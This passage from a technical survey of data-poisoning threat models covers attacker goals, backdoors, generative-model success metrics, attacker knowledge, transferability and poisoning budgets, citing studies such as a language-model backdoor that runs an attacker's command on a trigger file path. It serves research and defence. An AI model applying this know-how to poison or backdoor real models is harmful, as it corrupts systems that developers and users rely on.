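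Muñoz-González and colleagues take the same view of their third component. They say an error-specific attack can violate integrity or availability, and can be targeted or indiscriminate. Cinà and colleagues also define the components separately, but their overview of the field links indiscriminate poisoning with availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning with integrity. Two of the four spam examples fit no category in that overview, namely the focused attack and the spammer who needs only one of many variants to get through.

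The disagreement over the spammer comes from different meanings of "indiscriminate". Barreno and colleagues call the spammer indiscriminate because any spam getting through will do, while legitimate mail still arrives as usual. For Cinà and colleagues, an indiscriminate attack can affect any input, including legitimate ones. Such an attack disturbs normal operation, so it cannot be an integrity violation under their definition and is almost automatically linked with availability.

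The link between targeted attacks and integrity is weaker. A filter that loses one company's bid violates availability for that company, even if it handles everyone else's mail correctly. Cinà and colleagues call their overview simplified, and it works better as a summary of the image-classification attacks they survey than as a rule about what attackers can want.

Whether the attack on the digit 8 violates integrity or availability depends on the application. Muñoz-González and colleagues call it a targeted availability attack. Cinà and colleagues cite the same paper for its formulation of targeted poisoning, which they class as an integrity violation. If a fraudster writes an 8 on a form and wants a machine to read it as a 3, the fraudster's own input gets past the system, which is an integrity violation. If the machine misreads the 8s of ordinary customers, they lose a working service,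 which is an availability violation. The function A is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to state who submits the affected inputs and who suffers from the errors.

The word "targeted" adds to the confusion because authors apply it to different components. Muñoz-González and colleagues use it for attacks on particular inputs, as the Berkeley taxonomy does. They point out that Papernot and colleagues, in 2016 work on evasion, used it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label. Muñoz-González and colleagues call those attacks error-specific. An attack that makes a classifier label every image "cat" is targeted in Papernot's sense but indiscriminate in the Berkeley taxonomy. Cinà and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate category from targeted attacks, although a backdoor also affects only chosen inputs. In *PoisonForge*, the target is a whole task, such as writing a poem from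 a title.

Attacks on particular inputs also vary in the size of their target. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack by Koh and Liang on individual test images and one by Jagielski and colleagues on a subpopulation, a group of inputs with similar features. The attack on 8s covers an entire class. An attack on one known image can exploit its peculiarities, while an attack on a class has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Success rates for the two are therefore not comparable, even if both papers call their attack targeted.

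### Backdoors and normal behaviour

A backdoor attacker wants two things at once: a wrong answer when the trigger is present and a right answer when it is absent. Cinà and colleagues write this as the sum of two losses that the attacker minimises. With the sign reversed, so that a higher value is better for the attacker, the function is

$$A = -L(D_{val}, w) - L(D_{trig}, w)$$

D_val again contains clean examples with correct labels. D_trig contains examples with the trigger, labelled with the class the attacker has chosen.

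The second term alone would give a useless attack a perfect score. A street-sign classifier that answers "speed limit" to every image also gives that answer to every stop sign with the trigger on it, but its owner would notice the fault almost immediately. The first term penalises such a classifier. For targeted poisoning, Cinà and colleagues use the same formula with the chosen inputs in place of D_trig. Apart from the weight given to each term, both formulas are versions of the error-specific function, with the clean and relabelled examples combined in D′_val.

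The formula gives the two terms equal weight, but a real attacker might not. Normal behaviour matters especially when the victim hands the whole training process to an outside company that is the attacker. The victim can test the finished model on private data and reject it if the accuracy is poor. Cinà and colleagues therefore conclude that an attack that raises the general error rate is not feasible in this setting.

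Backdoors are also hard to classify. A backdoor is indiscriminate among inputs that contain the trigger, including inputs that do not exist yet, but has no intended effect on other inputs. The type of security violation depends on what the trigger does. If wearing a particular pair of sunglasses gets an intruder past a face-recognition system, the attack violates integrity. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes language models write gibberish, which is closer to a denial of service for anyone whose text contains the trigger.

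### Harm without wrong answers

Some attackers do not aim to cause errors. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) introduced a training-time attack that makes a model use more energy and respond more slowly on every input. Cinà and colleagues classify sponge poisoning as an availability attack and point out that it can work even when the victim checks the accuracy of an outsourced model.

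The attack exploits a shortcut in hardware. For any given input, many neurons in a network output zero, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping calculations with zeros. Sponge poisoning trains the network to output fewer of them. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), which applies the attack to small networks for mobile devices, gives the objective as maximising the number of non-zero activations, or neuron outputs. In the notation of the four-part model, the goal could be

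$$A = N(D_{val}, w) - \lambda\, L(D_{val}, w)$$

where N is the average number of non-zero activations per input and λ is the weight the attacker puts on keeping the answers correct. The 2022 paper reports that the attack can cancel almost all of the benefit of such chips. Error specificity does not apply to this goal, because the attacker wants no wrong output at all. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack either, so the victim would have to measure time or energy.

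It is less clear that sponge poisoning is data poisoning in the strict sense. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which studies energy attacks on spiking neural networks, describes the sponge-poisoning attacker as someone who controls a fraction of the training data. But in the 2022 paper, the attacker controls some of the updates to the model, for example as an outside company that trains it. In the mobile version, the attacker runs a different training step on a chosen share of the examples, which someone who could only edit the examples could not do. These experiments therefore show that an attacker with some control over training can achieve the goal, but not whether altered data alone would be enough.

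Breaching privacy is the other goal that doesn't require the model to give a particular wrong answer. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses poisoning to help with membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis. The attacker in the paper wants to expose the training examples of one chosen class while limiting the damage to the model's performance on other classes.

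In the simpler of the two attacks, the attacker takes examples of the chosen class, say airplanes, from a separate collection of similar data, gives them random wrong labels and adds them to the training set. The model then has to distinguish correctly labelled airplanes from airplanes labelled "cat" or "truck". General features of airplanes do not help with this, so the model memorises details of individual images. It then tends to be more confident about airplanes it has trained on than about new ones, and an outsider can use that difference to identify the training images.

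Chen and colleagues measured the exposure by the AUC, the probability that a random training image gets a higher membership score than a random image from outside the training set. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For airplanes in a standard image dataset, adding 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.93. Because the AUC is an average and can hide severe exposure of a few people, they also report the share of training images that the outsider can identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of images from outside the training set.

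Cinà and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had considered a poisoning attack on privacy, and they left privacy out of their overview. This was out of date by the time their survey appeared in a journal in 2023, because Chen and colleagues had published such an attack in 2022 and cited two concurrent works with the same kind of goal. The four-part model can accommodate these attacks, since A could be the AUC. But this A cannot be calculated from clean validation data alone, because it compares the trained model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on other data. The specificity of the attack also takes on another meaning, because the targets are people or items in the training set instead of future inputs.

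### Measuring success in generative models

A request for a poem has no single correct answer, so the loss on a correct label is a poor measure of harm to a language model. *PoisonForge* uses a simpler check. Its attacker wants the model to mention something, such as the country Guatemala, whenever it performs the target task. For a request x, the score S(x) is 1 if the model's output contains at least one of the attacker's terms and 0 if it does not. The benchmark then calculates two averages:

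$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T_{target}}[S(x)], \qquad \text{SOR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T_{benign}}[S(x)]$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of outputs on the target task that contain a term. The spillover rate (SOR) is the same share on other tasks. The attacker wants an ASR near 1 and an SOR near 0. The benchmark estimates spillover from 500 requests, drawn from 50 tasks that were not in the training data. It also includes three standard tests of general ability, because a model could avoid mentioning Guatemala on other tasks and still become worse at them.

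The benchmark has different levels of error specificity. In "fixed" mode the attacker wants one exact term, and in "category" mode any member of a class will do, such as any country in Central America. Category mode was more effective when the term was a year, but fixed mode was far more effective when it was a person's name, so the wider goal is not always easier to reach.

The main results cover 16 variants of the attack on 12 models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. On the poem-writing task, the average success rate was 38.8%. Eleven of the models exceeded 70% in the variant that worked best against them, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Success fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs, even though a longer text has more room for the term.

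Average spillover was 0.47%, and the models had never mentioned the terms on the other tasks before the poisoned training. The paper's abstract reports spillover below 0.5%, which is true of the average but not of every model. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.33% and 1.38%, and spillover in a single variant reached 6.6%. Scores on the three standard tests changed by about one percentage point on average.

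To rank outcomes by a single A, the analyst has to decide how much spillover the attacker will tolerate. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.8% success with 1.38% spillover, while the attack on Qwen-2-7B averaged 37.1% with 0.18%. An attacker who cares only about success prefers the Llama result. If the attacker counts each point of spillover as a loss of ten points of success, perhaps because spillover might lead to discovery, the Llama result is worth 43.8 − 13.8 = 30.0 and the Qwen result 37.1 − 1.8 = 35.3. *PoisonForge* reports the two rates separately, so an analyst can apply the weighting that suits the attacker.

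The word check measures only whether a term appears, so a poem that mentions Guatemala once counts the same as one that mentions it five times, and praise counts the same as abuse. This is adequate for an attacker who wants a name to appear, but an analyst modelling one who wants to change readers' opinion of a country would need a function that scores what the text says about that country.

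## The attacker's knowledge

An attacker who has settled on a goal still has to choose poisoned examples that will achieve it. This means predicting what the victim's model will learn from them, and the prediction depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues write this knowledge as

$$\theta = (D, X, M, w)$$

for the training data, feature set, learning algorithm and trained parameters. A hat marks anything that the attacker can only estimate. For example, D̂ is a substitute for the real training data, and ŵ are the parameters that result from training on it. For SpamBayes, X is the set of words the filter looks at, and M is the procedure that turns counts into scores.

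A spammer who wants to get past a finished filter needs its current parameters, which are its word scores, whereas a poisoner needs the scores it will have after its next training run. Someone who knows D, X and M can calculate these in advance for SpamBayes, but someone who knows only the current scores cannot, because how far a score moves depends on how many stored emails contain the word. Even full knowledge leaves some doubt with neural networks, since training usually starts from random parameters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, train each poisoned network from eight random starting points and count how often the attack works.

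### From perfect to zero knowledge

Putting hats on different components gives the standard settings.

| Setting | θ | An attacker on the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, M, w) | An administrator with copies of the archive and the filter |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (D̂, X, M, ŵ) | A sender who knows that the victim runs SpamBayes and collects similar mail elsewhere |
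| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner, real data | (D, X, M̂, ŵ) | Someone with a leaked copy of the archive who does not know which filter trains on it |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner, surrogate data | (D̂, X, M̂, ŵ) | A sender who knows which words the filter looks at, but has neither the archive nor the algorithm |
| Zero knowledge | (D̂, X̂, M̂, ŵ) | A sender who knows only that there is a spam filter |

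Muñoz-González and colleagues use "surrogate learner" for the setting where the attacker has the real training data, while Biggio and Roli use it for the setting with surrogate data. The setting affects how to interpret a failed attack. If the attacker had the real data, the likely cause is the difference between the surrogate's algorithm and the target's, but if the attacker had only surrogate data, that data may be the cause.

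The colour labels are also unreliable, so writing out the tuple is clearer. Biggio and Roli call an attacker who has to estimate the data and the algorithm "gray-box". In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), including Biggio and Roli, call the same attacker "black-box".

Both 2017 papers also include an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but uses a surrogate because optimising an attack against the algorithm itself is too hard. One such algorithm is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its output changes in jumps, so an attacker who relies on gradients has to work with a smoother model even if they know everything about the forest.

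Nor does a hat show how good an estimate is. Take the earlier mailbox of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, in which a client's surname occurs in 20 ham emails and no spam. An attacker wants to raise the surname's raw score to 0.8, and estimates from a surrogate mailbox of the same size that it occurs in 10 ham emails. By that estimate, 41 junk emails containing the surname are enough. In the real mailbox they produce a score of only

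$$\frac{5000 \times 41}{5000 \times 41 + 5041 \times 20} \approx 0.67.$$

An attacker with the archive would know to send 82. But an attacker who can easily send 200 doesn't need to know the exact count, so greater capability can make up for poorer knowledge. The FAIL model, a 2018 alternative to the four-part model, describes partial knowledge in more detail.

### Why zero knowledge is never zero

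Several papers claimed that an attacker who can send inputs to the system and see its answers needs no substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data. Biggio and Roli object that such an attacker still knows what the system is for, and can infer a good deal from that.

If a malware detector runs each program and watches what it does, adding code that never executes will not change the detector's decision. To have any effect, the attacker must know, or find out, that the detector's features come from the program's behaviour. With image classifiers the features are even more obvious, since the input is pixels. Similarly, anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that its training data consists of pictures of those animals, even without knowing which pictures.

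Biggio and Roli therefore put a hat on every component of θ in this setting, marking each as an estimate. Their argument is sound, and it means that an analyst who claims a system resists "zero-knowledge" attackers has to state what those attackers can guess about the task. A poisoning attacker must at least know what kind of material ends up in the training set.

The hat notation does not distinguish components that the attacker replaces with a surrogate from components that the attack does not need. Cinà and colleagues separate the two in their table of published attacks. For example, an attacker who flips labels at random makes no estimate of the algorithm M, so the attack works equally well with any level of knowledge about it, though it is usually weaker than an optimised attack.

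### Feedback and test inputs

The 2014 checklist by Biggio and colleagues included feedback from the classifier, but the tuple does not. Biggio and Roli treat feedback as a way to improve the attacker's estimates. The attacker can use the system's outputs to label surrogate data or to make a surrogate model behave more like the real one.

Feedback from queries is less useful for poisoning than for evasion. A spammer who tests an email on a finished filter learns at once whether it gets through, but the test doesn't show how poisoning would change the filter. To see that, the attacker has to wait for the victim to retrain, which might happen once a week, and each attempt leaves suspicious mail in the archive. Cinà and colleagues observe that most black-box poisoning attacks rely on surrogates rather than queries. Two attackers with the same θ may still differ in whether they can query the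 system, so the analyst has to specify query access separately. Demontis and colleagues do this, and assume that the attacker cannot query the system.

The entry for test data that Cinà and colleagues added to the list covers an assumption that earlier papers had left unstated.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to misclassify one particular photograph of a stop sign. In a common type of attack, the attacker uses that photograph to calculate slight changes to a training image of another class, so that the network's internal representations of the two images nearly match. If the network later sees the same sign in different light, its representation of the sign may no longer be close to that of the poisoned image, and the attack may fail. Cinà and colleagues criticise studies that design and test an attack on the same image, because a high success rate there does not guarantee success on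 even slightly different ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this problem in their attack on the digit 8 by designing it on one set of 8s and testing it on another.

Whether the assumption is realistic depends on who supplies the input. Someone uploading a file to a malware scanner can choose every byte in advance, but an intruder walking past a camera cannot know exactly what image it will record. The focused attack on SpamBayes succeeded much less often when the contractor had to guess the words of the competitor's bid.

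### The first transfer experiments

Transferability is how well an attack built against a surrogate works on the real target. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test of transferability for poisoning attacks. They gave the attacker the real training data but not the algorithm.

The experiments used two datasets, one of 4,601 emails described by which of 54 words they contain, and one of 530 ransomware programs and 549 harmless ones described by 400 features of their behaviour. The classifiers were logistic regression and Adaline, which are both linear (they add up weighted features), and a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. Each classifier trained on 100 examples plus up to 20 poisoned ones, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

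An attacker with perfect knowledge and control of 15% of the training data could raise the error on the email data to about 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network. Poisoned examples designed for one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the network. Examples designed for the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

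The same paper tested a much larger network, with over 450,000 parameters, on images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images among 1,000, designed for logistic regression, raised its error from 2% to 4.3%, whereas random label flips raised it to only 2.1%. The same poisoned images had no effect on the large network. Images designed for the large network were no better than random label flips against logistic regression, but this second result is weak evidence about transfer because those images barely harmed the large network itself.

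Demontis and colleagues ran a more systematic study in which the attacker knows neither the training data nor the algorithm. The main task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones, or 20% of the total. They built attacks on eight surrogates, using a simple and a complex version of each of four learning algorithms. The complex versions use less regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, so they can fit their training data more closely. The targets were the same eight models plus random forests and neural networks. They repeated the experiments on ten random splits of the data and ran a second set on photographs of faces.

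In poisoning, the best surrogate was generally as complex as the target, whereas in evasion simple surrogates did best against most targets. The exceptions in poisoning were simple logistic and ridge surrogates, whose attacks generally transferred better to linear targets. A poisoner therefore gains from knowing how heavily the victim regularises the model, even without knowing anything else about it. Random forests were quite robust to poisoning, and so were neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such models are flexible enough to fit a few odd examples without changing how they classify the rest.

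### A measure of what knowledge is worth

Demontis and colleagues also give a formula for how much an attacker loses by using a surrogate. Imagine moving one poisoned example slightly, for instance by changing a few pixels. The gradient g points in the direction that increases the target's loss fastest, and its length ‖g‖ is the rate of increase. An attacker who knows the target moves the example a distance ε in the direction of g, and gains about ε‖g‖. An attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient ĝ instead. The share of the possible gain that this attacker gets is

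$$\frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|\,\|g\|} = \cos \alpha,$$

where α is the angle between the two gradients. At 60 degrees the attacker gets half of the possible gain, and at 90 degrees nothing. At a larger angle the change makes the attack weaker.

This separates the attacker's knowledge from the target's weakness. The length of g depends only on the target and tends to be greater for complex models than for simple ones of the same type. The angle depends on how well the surrogate approximates the target. In the experiments, surrogates with smaller angles transferred better. A real attacker can't measure the angle because that requires the target's gradient, but an analyst who has the target can use it to compare surrogates without running every attack.

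Demontis and colleagues found that, for some pairs of models, the attack built on the surrogate caused more errors than the attack built on the target itself. Under the formula, a surrogate can at best equal perfect knowledge, because a cosine is never greater than 1, but the formula holds only for small changes. A full attack takes many steps and can get stuck at a point where every small change weakens it, even though a stronger attack exists further away. A smoother surrogate sometimes leads the search past such points.

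### Surrogates in recent attacks

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that transfer varies with the type of attack. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies recommender systems, where an attacker registers fake users to promote certain items. The attacker knows the real users' activity, which platforms often expose through public profiles, but not which model makes the recommendations. One test used an existing attack to promote five randomly chosen films in a standard dataset of film ratings. The films appeared in users' top ten 32% more often when the victim used the same model as the surrogate, and 16%, 22% and 18% more often with three other models. The attack therefore kept roughly half to two thirds of its effect when the models differed.

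Xie and colleagues try to reduce this loss by preparing for an unfavourable victim. After training the surrogate, they look for a small change to its parameters that weakens the attack as much as possible. They then adjust the fake users to work against this altered surrogate, and repeat the process. They report that the method makes several existing attacks transfer significantly better. The method assumes that a slightly altered copy of one model can stand in for models with a different structure, which they do not prove mathematically.

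*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) considers an attacker who knows even less about the target, a model trained on program code. The attacker trains surrogate models on public code and uses them to design triggers, but the victim trains on other code, may use another architecture, and collects only some of the poisoned samples. The paper treats the difference between the two datasets as a central difficulty, which the attacker in the recommender study does not face because they have the real data.

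Some backdoors seem to work well even when the attacker designs them on a surrogate model that differs from the victim's. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) presents a backdoor that makes the victim assign images with a trigger to several classes instead of one. The paper reports high transferability when the surrogate's architecture and training method vary and the victim stays the same. Xu and colleagues say that using a surrogate severely reduces the performance of attacks that target a single chosen image through invisible changes to correctly labelled training images.

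The difference probably arises because some attacks depend more than others on the details of the victim network. Many kinds of network can learn to associate a visible patch with a certain label. But tiny changes to an image may bring it close to the chosen target in one network's internal representation and leave it far away in another's. Cinà and colleagues describe attempts to solve this by designing the poisoned images against several surrogates at once, and conclude that targeted attacks in black-box settings still need more study.

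### The case for assuming perfect knowledge

Many evaluations give the attacker perfect knowledge, although few real attackers have it. The justification is that this represents the worst case. Let D* be the best attack for someone who knows θ, and let D̂* be the attack that a less informed person chooses from the same feasible set Φ. Then

$$A(D^{\star}, \theta) \geq A(\hat{D}^{\star}, \theta)$$

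because D* is by definition the permitted dataset with the highest value of A. In other words, extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. A defence that withstands D* therefore withstands every less informed attacker with the same goal and the same capability. This also spares the defender from having to guess what will leak, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

The best possible attack with perfect knowledge does at least as much damage as any attack with less knowledge, but a numerical search may not find it. Muñoz-González and colleagues write that perfect knowledge shows "upper bounds" on the damage, while Biggio and Roli more carefully write "empirical upper bounds". Demontis and colleagues use the latter phrase too, even though some surrogate attacks in their own experiments did more damage than the attack with perfect knowledge. A defence that withstands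 one attack with perfect knowledge may therefore fail against an attacker who knows less but searches better. An evaluator can partly guard against this by also running attacks built on surrogates and reporting the greatest damage observed, but only a proof can rule out a more damaging attack.

An evaluation that assumes perfect knowledge must also specify which inputs it tests, because success varies between them. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker the training data, the architecture, the training method and the target image. With 1% of the training data poisoned, they tried to make the network classify each of 100 plane images from a standard dataset as each of nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks worked in all eight training runs, while 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of them. Images that a clean network classified consistently throughout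 training were harder to attack. For some of the intended wrong labels, the success rate on these images fell to 47.28%, compared with 93.83% on images that were difficult for the clean network.

Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should concentrate on the hardest images, since an attack that works only on easy ones is less of a threat than its average success rate suggests. This is a good test of an attack's power, but the worst case for a defender depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs only some plane to be misclassified can pick the easiest image, so the average understates the danger. If the attacker needs one particular image, the defender should look at the success rate for that image.

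Overestimating the attacker also has drawbacks, as Huang and colleagues warned. Cinà and colleagues note that more strongly regularised classifiers tend to resist poisoning better but are slightly less accurate on clean data. Suppose that filter A misfiles 2% of legitimate mail in normal use, 30% after an attack with perfect knowledge and 4% after an attack based on surrogate mail. Filter B, which is more strongly regularised, misfiles 5%, 10% and 6%. B does better in a test that assumes perfect knowledge, but if all real attackers have to rely on surrogate mail, A is better whether or not anyone attacks. During attacks, B has the lower average error if more than one attacker in eleven has perfect knowledge. That threshold rises when periods without attacks are included, because B then misfiles an extra 3% of legitimate mail.

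## The attacker's capability

The attacker's capability specifies what the attacker can change. An attacker may know exactly which poisoned examples would do the most damage but have no way to get them into the training set. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe capability in terms of influence and constraints on manipulation.

Influence describes which stages of the system the attacker can reach. Every poisoner can change training data, but some attacks also need control over the inputs to the finished model. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, say that backdoor attacks require access to those inputs. In some cases, however, the victim may supply the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes a language model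 run an attacker's command when a request mentions a file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's machines. Cinà and colleagues add another kind of influence, control over the training process itself.

### The feasible set

The constraints on manipulation determine the feasible set Φ(D_c), which contains every dataset the attacker could make from the original samples D_c. If the attacker can only send mail, D_c might be 101 junk emails, and Φ(D_c) then contains every set of 101 emails with the same headers, any text in the body and the label "spam". If the attacker is an administrator who can only change labels, the text of each email stays the same and the labels vary.

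The feasible set grows quickly with the number of emails and the number of labels the attacker can change. If the administrator can relabel at most two of ten emails, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible datasets, including the unchanged one. If the administrator can relabel up to five of 100, there are about 79 million. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the most damaging labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so researchers use approximations.

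An attacker who changes the content of examples needs a different description. Biggio and Roli limit the distance between the original and the altered example, and give each feature a permitted range. They apply these limits to evasion, but the same limits can describe an attacker who alters training examples and leaves their labels alone:

$$\Phi(D_c) = \left\{ \{(x'_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{m} \;:\; d(x_i, x'_i) \leq d_{max}, \;\; x_{lb} \leq x'_i \leq x_{ub} \right\}$$

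Here m is the number of samples in D_c, x_i is an original example with label y_i, and x′_i is the altered version. The function d measures the size of a change, and d_max is the largest size allowed. The vectors x_lb and x_ub hold the lowest and highest permitted values of each feature.

The choice of d determines what kinds of changes the attacker can make. In a greyscale image, for example, pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If d is the sum of the changes to all pixels and d_max is 2,550, the attacker can turn ten black pixels white. If d is the largest change to any single pixel and d_max is 8, the attacker can change every pixel, but none of them conspicuously.

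The permitted range for each feature can express other restrictions. Someone who can put a sticker on a stop sign but can't alter the background has a range of zero for every background pixel. If a malware detector counts the instructions in a program, an attacker can easily add instructions that never run, but removing instructions might break the program, so the lower limit for each count is its original value. Biggio and colleagues add that an attacker can't always change features independently. For instance, pasting a dictionary into an email also makes the email longer.

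Evasion and poisoning attacks face different constraints. A spammer trying to get past a trained filter has to keep the advertisement readable. A poisoning email has to enter the training set with the label the attack needs, but it doesn't have to sell anything. Muñoz-González and colleagues treat the label requirement as an extra constraint because poisoners usually don't assign the labels.

Expanding an attacker's feasible set never reduces the damage they can do, because every dataset that was possible before is still possible. Even certified defences have proved guarantees only against attacks within a stated feasible set.

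### Control over labels

The attacker changes only the labels in a label-flip attack and only the examples themselves in a clean-label attack. Cinà and colleagues reserve the term "clean-label" for changes so slight that each example still visibly belongs to its class.

Label flipping suits an attacker who can edit stored data or whose feedback is used as labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or reject its verdict. A malicious user could gradually corrupt the detector by repeatedly rejecting correct verdicts. A careful reviewer could catch this by comparing the files with their labels.

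A clean-label attack can work even if experts check every label. In feature collision, for example, the attacker alters a training image so that the network's internal representation of it matches that of a chosen photograph. An altered picture of a dog still looks ordinary to an expert, who labels it "dog".

Lu and colleagues found that attacks using only the training data, such as label flipping, are weak and often fail against deep neural networks, so an attacker who can change labels can't necessarily mount a strong attack.

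An attack without control over labels is not always a clean-label attack in the narrow sense, which requires the attacker to make only slight changes to the data. In the dictionary attack, the sender can't choose labels and the filter's owner correctly labels the emails as spam, but the sender adds tens of thousands of words.

An attacker can create wrongly labelled examples without changing any labels. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) simulated an attacker who could replace images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, but could not edit the captions. The attacker replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the collection, a model trained on the altered data assigned a chosen image to the attacker's class in 60% of attempts. An analyst should therefore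 record when the label is fixed and whether anyone can change the content afterwards.

### Adding examples and altering them

Lu and colleagues assume that an attacker can normally only add examples, because altering the existing ones would mean breaking into the defender's database. Whether the attacker adds or alters examples affects how much damage a given number of them can do.

In the earlier example of the pill advertisement, relabelling 400 stored spam emails as ham lowered the raw spam score of the pill's name from 0.990 to 0.22. Suppose another attacker can add emails that contain the name and are labelled "ham". Adding 400 of them lowers the score only to 0.57, because the 500 stored emails that name the pill still count as spam. This attacker would need to add about 2,600 emails to reach 0.22.

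The difference also affects what a percentage means. Lu and colleagues define the poisoning budget ε as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. An attacker who adds examples then controls a share of the final training set equal to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

In their transfer experiments, Demontis and colleagues added 125 poisoned images to 500 clean ones. The poisoning budget was therefore 25% when measured against the clean data, but 20% of the final set. An attacker who doubles the size of a dataset by adding examples controls half of the final set. Adding more examples can never raise that share to 100%, but an attacker who can alter existing data can reach it.

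### Three learning settings

The three settings that Cinà and colleagues added to the model differ in what the attacker can change.

| Setting | Who trains the model | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The victim | Part of the collected training data |
| Fine-tuning | The victim, starting from a pretrained model | Part of the fine-tuning data, or the pretrained model if its source is untrustworthy |
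| Outsourced training | An outside company, which is the attacker | The data and the whole training process |

In one form of fine-tuning, the pretrained part of the model stays fixed and converts each input into an internal representation. Only a classifier on top of it learns from the new data. Fine-tuning sets also tend to be much smaller than the data for training from scratch. A hundred poisoned examples are 10% of a set of 1,000 but 0.0001% of a set of 100 million.

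When training is outsourced, the poisoning budget hardly limits an attacker who builds the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that research has concentrated on attackers who poison 5% of the data or less, because an outsider has to avoid alerting the developer. A malicious model builder can poison all of it. The customer supplies a dataset but never learns what the builder trained on. If the builder also changes the training procedure, the attack goes beyond data poisoning and becomes what the NIST taxonomy calls model poisoning.

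The customer can, however, test the finished model. Suppose the customer has 1,000 private examples and requires at least 900 correct answers. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would get about 700 right, give or take 14, and has practically no chance of passing. The customer rejects it, and the attacker has only caused a delay. But a backdoored model that is right on 95% of ordinary inputs passes easily.

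A test of general ability can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned language models with a clean one, all with 4 billion parameters, on five standard tests of this kind. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

An accuracy test doesn't rule out all general damage. If an honest company would have delivered 95% accuracy, a dishonest one can deliver 91% and still pass the customer's test nearly nine times out of ten. The test protects the customer only against accuracy below its threshold. Sponge poisoning, which slows a model down, also passes the test.

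Developers who train their own models can also test them, but testing protects them less. They often take the test set from the same collection as the training set, so it may contain poison too. A bad result doesn't show which examples to remove. If an organisation switches off its ruined spam filter, the spammer has got what they wanted, whereas a customer who rejects an outsourced model can hire another company.

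### A share of the data or a number of examples

In their table of attacks, Cinà and colleagues grade the attacker's budget by the percentage of the training set that is poisoned. Up to 10% counts as small, up to 30% as medium and anything more as high. Souly and colleagues poisoned 0.00016% of the training text for their largest model, about 60,000 times less than the upper limit of "small". A scale like this can't distinguish between the attacks that matter most for language models, and a percentage may not be the right measure at all.

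For attacks on a model's overall quality, there is a good theoretical reason to use one. If a share ε of the training data is poisoned and data are plentiful, training in effect looks for the parameters w that minimise

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{clean}(w) + \varepsilon\,L_{poison}(w).$$

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) predicts how damage grows with the poisoned share of the training data, ε, if the losses on clean and poisoned data are both smooth. A small share of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Since the loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, the damage is proportional to ε², so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. The prediction depends only on the share, so doubling both the clean and the poisoned data would leave the damage unchanged.

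Their experiments with language models gave a different curve. They measured the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, where a higher perplexity means that the model predicts the text less well. The results fitted

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

but the exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Even for overall quality, then, the share alone doesn't determine the damage.

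Halder and colleagues found something similar in a simpler regression model that they could solve mathematically. In one version, reducing the poisoned share 100-fold reduces the damage about 22-fold if the number of parameters grows in step with the amount of data, and 1,000-fold if data are far more plentiful than parameters.

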